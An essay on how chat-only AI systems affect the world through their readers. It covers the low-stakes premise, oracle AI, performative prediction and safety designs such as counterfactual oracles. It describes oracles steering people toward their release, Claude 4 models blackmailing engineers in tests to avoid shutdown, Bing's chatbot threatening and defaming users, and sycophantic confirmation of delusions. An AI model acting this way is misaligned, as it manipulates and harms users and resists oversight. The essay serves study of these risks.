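# How chatbots that can only write text affect the world through their users

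## Chat-only systems and the claim that their stakes are low

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages with written replies. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of human writing. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*. People use them for help with code, homework and private troubles.

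Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister. He pastes her last message into a chatbot and asks how to reply. The chatbot drafts a short, firm message saying he needs some distance. He thinks the draft puts it better than he could have. He sends it, and his sister stops calling.

The chatbot can affect the sister in four steps: it writes a text, the text changes the reader's mind (he now thinks he wants distance), he acts (he presses send), and the action affects his sister, who never used the chatbot. The process can fail at any step. He might find the draft cold and close the window, or agree with it and never send it, or send it to a sister who laughs it off. So evidence about one step is not necessarily evidence about the next. A survey answer that changes after a conversation shows that the reader's view changed, but not whether the reader will act on it.

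Exchanges much like this one happen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. In one cluster, users repeatedly asked for word-for-word romantic messages, and the chatbot wrote them, including emoji and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages came back and expressed regret ("it wasn't me"). Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600. The researchers think the true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to return and report it.

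*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a randomised trial that measured both whether people acted on a chatbot's advice and how they fared afterwards. The 2,302 participants, all British residents, talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, against 59.5% of the hobby group. Many participants therefore seem to have acted on the advice, but the two groups did not differ in well-being at that point, so the effect of discussing personal matters with the chatbot looks very small, at least on this measure.

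The 75.6% figure should be discounted somewhat, because participants reported their own behaviour and some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The chatbot also gave tips to the hobby group, and every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how many people would have done the same things anyway.

### When the moving part is a person

In control engineering, an actuator is the part of a machine that turns a signal into a change in the world, such as the motor that opens a valve. In a chat-only deployment, an AI system can reply in text but cannot run code, send messages, spend money or operate other software. It has no equivalent of the motor, only a text channel, which is the written replies it gives its reader. If the system has an actuator at all, it is the text together with the person who acts on it.

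A chat-only system acts through its users. Unlike a motor, which turns whenever it receives a signal, a user can refuse, misunderstand, delay or ask a friend first. In the British trial, about a quarter of the people who received personal advice said they had not followed it. But users can also fill in the gaps in a vague suggestion, and they have bank accounts, jobs, families and passwords. The range of things a chat-only system might bring about is therefore about as wide as the range of things its users can do, though it has only loose control over any of them. Users also remember their conversations, and many conversations over time may change them.

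Many assistants in 2026 have tools that let them search the web, run programs or send email on a user's behalf. Their replies can still affect the people who read them, apart from anything the tools do. These effects are easier to overlook than those of the tools, because the text seems harmless by comparison.

### The low-stakes premise

The low-stakes premise is the claim that a chatbot's errors or bad aims can do little damage, because each reply matters little and nothing happens until a person reads it and decides to use it. There are good reasons to believe this. Most replies concern things like a spreadsheet formula, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. A person who makes a bad decision can usually apologise, move the money back or change the plan. Developers who see a model failing can also retrain it before the failures accumulate.

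The evidence on ordinary use gives this some support. When Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the replies that their automatic filter had flagged, they judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have met at least one. There is also a gap between what chatbots achieve in experiments and what they seem to achieve outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone who is already listening is the easy part, and that getting hold of their attention is much harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view: AI systems beat professional persuaders in contrived set-ups, but their visible influence on the world is smaller than those results would suggest. (Simon's bottleneck matters less for personal advice, where the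 user has opened the conversation and is waiting for the answer.)

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the most precise definition of "low stakes" in *Low stakes alignment*, where he calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". All that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

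Christiano also gives a formal version, in which *T* is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train on the results of an earlier one. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always did what its developers wanted, within a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss, so the allowed loss per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. But the guarantee is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage the system can do before developers can retrain it, is small compared with everything at stake.

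Christiano offered low stakes as a simplifying assumption for research and did not claim that it describes chatbots. Checking chatbots against the assumption is still useful, and they don't fully meet it.

ρ is a maximum, not an average. Little is at stake in a reply about a spreadsheet, but the same product also answers people in crisis, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Correcting a fault also takes time. If a chatbot holds a hundred million conversations a day, the figure those researchers use for illustration, and its developer needs a month to notice a fault and release a corrected model, about three billion conversations take place in between. Most of them would be harmless, so multiplying their number by the worst case greatly overstates the damage. Still, low stakes per reply are not enough to make ρ*k* small.

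Retraining also requires somebody to see the failure. In the example of the quarrel, the transcript ends with a well-written draft and perhaps a word of thanks, but it doesn't show the sister's silence. Christiano grants that the true value of a decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. For chat, the assumption that somebody will see the failure seems to me the weakest part of the premise, because the effect nearly always happens outside the transcript.

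Christiano is explicit that low stakes in each reply do not guarantee low stakes in total. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and argues that it could still deteriorate badly if people could not understand the pieces. Financial advice is a mild example. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, 83% of AI replies to money questions mentioned liquidity (keeping savings where one can get at them quickly), though only 6% of users had raised it. One such nudge hardly matters, but repeating it to everyone who asks could change how a population saves. The change might well be for the better, since MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would bring people closer to what standard economic models recommend.

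### What a good record in chat would prove

The claim that chat-only systems have low stakes matters beyond chat because people use chatbots' conduct as evidence about AI systems in general. For example, the forum post *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?* offers the guess that an ordinary user acting in good faith would almost never see a model lie, steal or break the law. It treats Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023 as the notable exception, and takes the lack of similar cases since then as evidence that the problem is largely gone.

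If chat really is low-stakes, a model's good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave when the stakes are high. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can safely train and test a model only where bad behaviour would be survivable, but must then rely on it where bad behaviour would be catastrophic.

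Good behaviour in chat does not always carry over to tool use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. It concluded that safety training made up almost entirely of ordinary chats had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that used tools. Another kind of chat training did carry over: when the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour in the tool-using tests fell to about zero. But the Claude 4 case shows that a model can behave acceptably in chat and still resort to blackmail in other settings. An observer with only the chat record could not have detected the problem.

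If conversation offers real opportunities to do harm, then a clean record in chat is better evidence of good motives, because the system has passed up those opportunities. But the harm could also already be happening in the setting everyone assumed was safe for testing. Carlsmith notes the extreme case of a superintelligence so good at manipulation that people could not safely hold any extended conversation with it.

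### The reader as check and the reader as target

The claim that chat-only systems have low stakes assumes that users check the output before it affects anything else, as an editor checks copy before it is printed. The main challenge to this claim is that the output may also change the user's judgement, whereas an editor is useful because their judgement does not depend on the copy. If a long conversation has shaped what someone believes, wants or fears, then the earlier replies have partly shaped their approval of the next one.

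Usually nobody but the user reads what a chatbot writes. El-Sayed and colleagues point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that a chatbot can adapt its approach to the user's responses during a conversation, and that there are far too many conversations for people to review. A friend might serve as a second reader, but users may be less inclined to ask one. In the experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend or a subject-matter expert, by a little over 0.6 standard deviations in each case.

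Several findings suggest that readers are a weak check on what chatbots write. In the British trial, participants followed more than 60% of the advice that an automatic grader had rated as high-stakes, not clearly less often than they followed trivial advice. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people composing text with AI suggestions, found that writers felt firmly in control while accepting suggestions that brought in new topics and framings, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that labelling text as AI-generated has not reduced its manipulative effect, and that people who know AI well are deceived as often as anyone else. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* highlights the report's concern with automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny, even when something contradicts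 it.

None of this shows that readers usually judge a chatbot's advice badly. In the British trial, the researchers removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so nearly all the advice was reasonable, and following reasonable advice on a serious matter is not poor judgement. The trial therefore does not show how many people would have followed bad advice, which is the number that matters most for the low-stakes premise.

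### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and dependence

Whether the reader still acts as a check on a chatbot depends on the kind of influence. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, and rational persuasion does this with reasons the person can inspect. For example, if a chatbot lists the fees of two pension funds and the reader checks the figures before switching, the chatbot has persuaded rationally and the reader has still acted as a check. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) states that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

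Manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, for example through deception or emotional pressure. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts' personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. However carefully readers weighed the arguments, they had no way to discover that the experience behind them was invented.

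Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED". This kind of error is hard for users to catch because the reply agrees with what they already think. Dan Jurafsky, who co-wrote a study of sycophantic advice, told Stanford (2026) that sycophancy is "a safety issue" and needs regulation like any other safety issue.

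A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or company, and this reliance is hard to give up or displaces other relationships. One example is a user who tells a chatbot that they cannot get through the day without it. Anna Gausen, in the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, calls the corresponding behaviour in the model "relationship-seeking", such as mirroring the user's emotions in ways that invite them to treat it as a social partner. A dependent user can still recognise poor advice, but may find it harder to reject when it comes from the chatbot they rely on for company.

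## The oracle argument: how answers can steer the people who ask

The people who are supposed to check a chatbot's replies may themselves be changed by those replies. Writers on AI worried about this decades before anyone could talk to a capable chatbot, when they discussed the oracle, an AI system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a forum about AI and rationality.) According to the oracle argument, such a system may be less safe than it looks, because it could choose its answers for what they make people do. It looks like a safe way to get the benefits of a very capable machine because it has no hands, money or network connection.

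### "Helpful advice" from a confined mind

A brief early version of the argument appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's life passes in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that, over some years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set the prisoner free.

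The masters in this story take the advice because it is helpful. If they checked only whether each suggestion worked, they would approve the ones that free the prisoner along with the rest. But Vinge's prisoner wants to leave because Vinge asks human readers to imagine themselves in the house, and a machine might not want to leave.

He was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

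Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed the idea at much greater length in *Thinking inside the box*, the argument's best-known source. According to LessWrong's summary, they reviewed physical security, ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy and the difficulty of programming an AI only to answer questions. They also warned that an oracle could exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people around it. They still concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems that are free to act, and did not claim that confinement is useless.

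Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a small formal model of the problem. They assumed a perfect box, meaning that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. A person asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a set *o*₁, *o*₂, … *o*ₙ, *e*. Most outputs end the episode. The output *e* eventually leads people to release the oracle, perhaps through a trick, a bribe or an answer whose consequences nobody foresaw. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises its reward picks *e*.

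The result follows directly from the assumptions, which the two authors deliberately made pessimistic. They wanted designs that would stay safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent, so they assumed that some sentence could free it and that the oracle could find that sentence. As informal evidence, they mention role-plays like the AI-box experiment popularized by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the person playing the AI surprisingly often persuaded the person guarding it to let it out.

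The argument rests on three premises:

1. Answers change what people do.
2. The system can predict those changes well enough to tell which answer leads where.
3. Something in its goal or its training favours some of those changes over others.

An oracle steers people, in the oracle argument's sense, only if all three premises hold. If only the first holds, its answers affect people without being chosen for those effects, much as a misprinted timetable makes some people miss their trains. If the second also holds, the system could predict how its answers will affect people, but it would still have no reason to use those predictions.

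The third premise is the most disputed. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that it holds for any oracle. An intelligent system has to pick out the few correct beliefs from a great many incorrect ones, so it must have correct beliefs as a goal, and it might seize computing power to pursue that goal. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a procedure can be very good at reaching correct answers without ever comparing ways of changing the world. A pocket calculator is one example. A narrower case for the premise assumes only that the oracle is rewarded for accurate forecasts, not that it wants freedom or power.

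### Forecasts that make themselves true

A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about what it forecasts because people act on it. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) gives a medical example. Doctors predict a poor outcome for Chris, a patient in a coma, so they withdraw life support. Chris dies, and the prediction comes true whether or not continued treatment would have led to a recovery. A hospital that checked its predictions against outcomes would count this one as correct.

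Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) applies the idea to AI through a story about a machine that makes predictions people act on. For example, suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the forecast is low, depositors leave their money in the bank and the true chance of failure is 2%, but a high forecast makes them rush to withdraw, which raises the true chance to 99%.

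Forecasts of 2% and 99% are both self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. An honest forecaster could publish either. Now suppose the oracle's reward depends on squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For a self-consistent forecast *p*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

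This gives 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the low forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the high one. A system that chose its forecasts only for accuracy would give the high forecast, which leads to a run on the bank but has about half the error. It would do so without lying to anyone or aiming to harm the bank.

The score here favours certainty, and the harm is a by-product. If the bank were sounder, so that a low forecast left only a 0.5% chance of a run, the calm month would have the lower error (about 0.005) and the same system would keep the depositors calm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a bank example in which the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it favours neither a quiet month nor a run, but it is higher at 60%.

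Scoring rules other than squared error also create the preference for certainty. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. When forecasts do affect outcomes, these rules therefore reward forecasts that make the world more predictable. In the worst case Hudson notes, this could include forecasts that lead to people's deaths, because dead people are much more predictable than live ones.

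### When the best score goes to a wrong forecast

Machine-learning researchers study these effects as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. In its opening example, a lender judges an applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic and stock-price forecasts similarly affect traffic and prices, and a model can have such effects without being superintelligent or anything people would call an oracle.

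They separate two things that a "good" model could mean. Write *D*(θ) for the data that the world produces when people use a model with settings θ, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ),

so that changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to judge them. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, taking those data as given. Retraining a stable model on the results of its own use would leave it unchanged.

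A simplified version of their coin example shows how the two differ. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because publishing it raises the probability from 70% to 75%. But a forecast of 83.3% has a lower expected squared error, 0.1833 against 0.1875, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

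So a forecaster that seeks the best score may shift its forecast away from the honest answers instead of just choosing between them. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent (leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero). They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, and the best-scoring forecast missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. These are toy worlds with simple reactions, so the figure is a poor guide to how large the error would be for a real forecaster. For questions with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes, but these rules still favour one of the extreme self-consistent forecasts over the others.

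Self-consistency has limits as a standard, because sometimes no forecast meets it. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under conditions that include people reacting to it without sudden jumps. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) places this result in a debate going back to the 1920s. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a case where the reaction does jump. Policy-makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents those cases. A high forecast therefore prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen, so no published number is correct.

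The best result of a warning may be that people act on it and the predicted harm never happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want such self-defeating predictions. An oracle rewarded for correct predictions about epidemics has some incentive to avoid effective warnings, because preventing an epidemic makes the prediction wrong.

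A bad forecast that has made itself true is also hard to detect afterwards. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that cannot be shown to be suboptimal using the data its own predictions induce. This weakens the low-stakes premise, which relies on developers noticing failures and retraining. In the bank example, developers checking their records after the run would find that the oracle had forecast 99% and been right.

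### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs to keep an oracle from using its answers to steer the people who ask. One of them, the counterfactual oracle, receives its reward only when nobody sees the answer.

The oracle first gives its answer *o* to a question about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months. With a small probability, an "erasure event" *E* then occurs: the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real value of *F* and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

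*R* = *I*ᴇ · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ᴇ is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. When people read the answer, *I*ᴇ is zero, and nothing they do can raise the reward. The oracle does best by reporting E(*F* | *E*), the value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads its answer.

This removes the oracle's reason to prefer the bank run. If the bank has a 2% chance of failing when no forecast appears, the oracle reports 2%. It also removes the oracle's reason to pick the sentence that leads to its release, because the oracle has been switched off by the time anyone reads the answer and can't gain anything from it.

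The answer still affects its readers, though. Suppose a shaky bank would have a 30% chance of failing if there were no forecast. The oracle reports 30%, depositors panic and the bank fails. The oracle had no incentive to cause the run, and its answer was correct for a world in which nobody read it, but the depositors still lose their money. This harm requires only the first premise, so removing the third doesn't prevent unintended side effects.

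Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the gap with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the company earned a fixed amount. When people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6. To come true once people saw it, the forecast for this company would have had to be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody saw.

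The design also restricts what people can ask. To find out whether a medical treatment works, they must try it when the answer is hidden, or there will be no result to score the answer against. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and answer for a world in which everybody has read the second oracle's reply.

One could avoid the erasures by asking an ordinary predictor what would happen if its output had no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests this, for example with the assumption that someone deletes the answer at once. But if the assumption contradicts what the system learned in training, the probability is undefined and any number may look acceptable. Heitzig objects more simply that anyone who reads the answer is not in a world where nobody read it, so for questions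 that depend on the reader's beliefs, the answer describes a world other than the reader's.

Separate forecasts for each possible response avoid this difficulty. In the Covid example, a forecaster can correctly state that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and neither statement becomes false when people act on it. But a forecaster may now misreport one option to get the other chosen. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, a decision-maker who wants a good outcome can choose an action with a 50% chance of it or one with a 25% chance. If the forecaster falsely gives the better action a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one. The forecaster then earns a higher expected logarithmic score (about −0.56 against −0.69), because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete,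 with each one's score reduced by the others' scores. Making the world more predictable then helps a forecaster's rivals just as much, which removes the incentive to misreport.

### Restricting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, allows people to read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. Its designers draw up a list *L* of permitted answers that they believe to be safe, in the strictest case only "yes" and "no". Another approach is to estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. (Researchers have since run an experiment that limited the length of an AI's messages to people.)

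If *L* is a list of companies and the question is which share will do best next week, one possible reward is

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. Picking the best performer earns 1 and picking the worst earns 0. The reward must cover a single answer. An oracle that cared about its total over many questions might spell out a dangerous message in pieces, each of them on the permitted list.

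Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose the designers trust five-bit messages, which allow 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. Unless the designers can check and reward the first half before requesting the second, both oracles gain if the halves combine into a message that frees them.

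Limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers makes it very hard for it to persuade people to release it, but it could still cause a bank run. If it is asked whether a bank will fail, answering "yes" could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which would make that answer right 99% of the time, compared with 98% for "no". An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore answer "yes".

Armstrong and O'Rourke saw this difficulty and advised using the design only for questions they called "top answer preserving", where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. Telling the two kinds apart takes some knowledge of how people will react, and the people asking may have less of it than the oracle does.

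The counterfactual oracle can write at any length because it gains nothing from its effect on readers. The low-bandwidth oracle may still gain from that effect, so its safety depends on the list of answers it can choose from. A commercial chatbot has neither protection. It writes freely to people who read everything, and companies train it partly on readers' reactions.

### Does a predictor have to choose?

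A serious objection to the third premise is that the bank example assumes a system that compares the two honest forecasts and chooses the one with the lower expected error. Ordinary training to predict does not obviously produce such a system.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a training procedure can treat the outcome as fixed and move the forecast towards it, without giving the forecast any credit for changing the outcome. Under suitable conditions, such training leads to self-consistent forecasts. When several such forecasts exist, the one it reaches depends on where training starts.

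Their bank example, which has self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, illustrates this. They give a formula for the true chance of a run after each forecast. If the first forecast is 50%, the true chance is 47.6%. Retraining moves the next forecast to 47.6%, the true chance falls a little further, and the process settles at 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, and the process climbs to 90%, making a run very likely even though nothing in the system preferred one.

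A predictor might even model how its forecasts influence people without using that influence. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) replies to Demski's parable by describing a predictor whose model of the world includes an accurate prediction machine as just one object among many. Such a system could forecast what people will do after reading its forecasts, yet never treat those forecasts as its own actions.

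Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version of the objection in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a predictor only on a fixed collection of data, so that neither its deployed answers nor their consequences feed back into training. The predictor would estimate what is probable given the data, without aiming for any particular outcome. They prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. The idea behind the proof is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would push it towards that pattern.

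The result does not cover honest mistakes, people who misuse accurate predictions, or systems that somebody builds around the predictor to pursue goals. A separate check is meant to hold back dangerous answers by using the predictor to estimate the harm of releasing each one.

Hudson describes several ways a model might come to prefer influential forecasts without being directly trained to. It may learn to search through candidate forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets may keep only the models with the best records, which rewards models for making their forecasts come true even if no single training step does. A model that learned from historical data, whose outcomes it could not affect, may also behave differently once it knows that people act on what it says. Hudson presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence that any of them occur in current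 systems.

Even if a system has no goals, something has to settle which of several self-consistent answers it gives. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, her chance of success becomes 10%, and the same holds for 80% and 90%. Her question gives no grounds for choosing among these numbers, so whichever one the oracle reports, it has made a decision about her company. Heitzig accepts that the oracle influences her, since she asked in order to be influenced, but he worries about its freedom to choose among the answers, which a capable system might learn to use for its own ends.

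He proposes reporting a range and fixing the rule for choosing it in advance. Under some conditions on how people react, the range runs from the chance of success with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that would be reached by starting from that chance and asking repeatedly. For the founder, one version of the rule gives a range that includes 10% but not 80% or 90%, and another gives everything from 10% to 90%. The wider range treats every possible future alike, but a founder deciding whether to keep going would learn very little from it.

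The objection succeeds against the strong claim that any sufficiently accurate predictor will manipulate its users. The third premise doesn't follow from intelligence or accuracy, so if it is true of a particular system, that is because of how people train, select or instruct that system. The objection is much weaker for chatbots, because companies train them partly on what human raters like. Bengio and colleagues note that such training explicitly rewards effects on the people who judge the output.

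### People can ignore answers

The other main objection concerns the first premise. Depositors can shrug at a forecast, and a supervisor can refuse to open the box.

An oracle optimized only for accuracy gains from steering people only if its influence is both large and reliable, and people's responses are not very reliable. In the bank example, the high forecast has the lower expected error only if it raises the chance of failure above 98%. If many depositors ignored it, so that the chance rose only to 40%, a forecast of 40% would have an expected error of 0.24, more than ten times that of the calm forecast. Such a system would then give the calm forecast.

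Partial indifference also reduces the number of honest answers. Oesterheld and colleagues show that there is only one self-consistent forecast if changing the forecast always moves the true probability by less than the change itself. But the forecaster can still have an incentive to exaggerate. In the coin example, the coin's probability moves by only a fifth of any change in the forecast, yet a forecaster seeking the best score does better by reporting 83.3% than the honest 75%.

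People will ignore an oracle only so far, because they consult it expecting to act on its answers. An oracle whose answers nobody used would not be worth building. In the British trial, most people who received personal advice said they had followed it. Ignoring only some of an oracle's answers is even harder, because the reader has to know which ones to ignore. Vinge's prisoner gives good advice throughout, so the masters would have to reject useful advice without being able to say what was wrong with it.

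### Which premises chatbots can test

Researchers have no superintelligent oracle to experiment on, but they can study chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people ask questions. The first premise is the easiest to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a chatbot's answer or not, then measure what they believe and do. To study effects like the bank run, they would also need participants who can see or anticipate one another's behaviour, since each depositor withdraws money partly because others might.

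The second premise can also be tested fairly simply. A researcher could ask a model to predict how particular readers will respond to several possible replies, then show those readers the replies and compare their responses with the predictions. But a model that failed this test could still steer people. If training keeps whatever wording has worked on people before, the model can learn effective wording without being able to predict whom it will move or explain why. Success at changing minds is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, and a lack of foresight provides only limited reassurance that a model won't steer its users.

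To test the third premise, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that favours forecasts it can make true might choose simple experiments more often, because their results are easy to predict. The researchers would then repeat the question, telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the preference for simple experiments disappears, the model was responding to its own influence and not just to what experiments are usually like.

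The test checks whether a chatbot prefers predictable outcomes. A chatbot trained on people's approval is more likely to favour replies that please them, so a good result would not show that the third premise is false for that chatbot. Researchers would also have to compare models before and after that training, and look at what the models say when the accurate answer is not the one the user wants to hear.

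## Threats: the Bing chatbot in February 2023

In early February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. It included a chatbot that ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Within about ten days the chatbot had threatened some of its users and insisted to another that he was in love with it. Those users published much of what it wrote, so we can check what each message asked for or threatened, whether the chatbot could have carried out its threats, and how the user responded.

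Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that the Bing chatbot could run searches and summarise the results. Its operating rules, which users extracted and the AI Incident Database reproduces, allowed up to three searches per turn. It could therefore look up the person it was talking to, but its only output was text. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, said that some users wanted the chatbot to book flights or send email, and that the company was noting such ideas for possible future releases.

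### The student who published its rules

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules, then posted them on Twitter. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that he asked the chatbot five days later what it knew about him. It listed accurate public details of his life and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Von Hagen's forum post, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, quotes another line: "My rules are more important than not harming you".

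The chatbot's request that von Hagen stop hacking it and respect its boundaries was fairly clear, but its threat was vague. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* describes an exchange in which the threat became specific. After von Hagen said it was bluffing, the chatbot replied that it could report his IP address and location to the authorities, expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree. It got his first name wrong and had no way to contact the authorities, an employer or a university.

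The threat to von Hagen's reputation was slightly less empty than the others, because the chatbot also wrote to other people. When a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked who had harmed it, it named von Hagen and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had also exposed its weaknesses. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained in The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* that the chatbot sometimes defamed real people. A chatbot could do some damage by repeating an accusation to everyone who asked, though there is no sign that this harmed either student.

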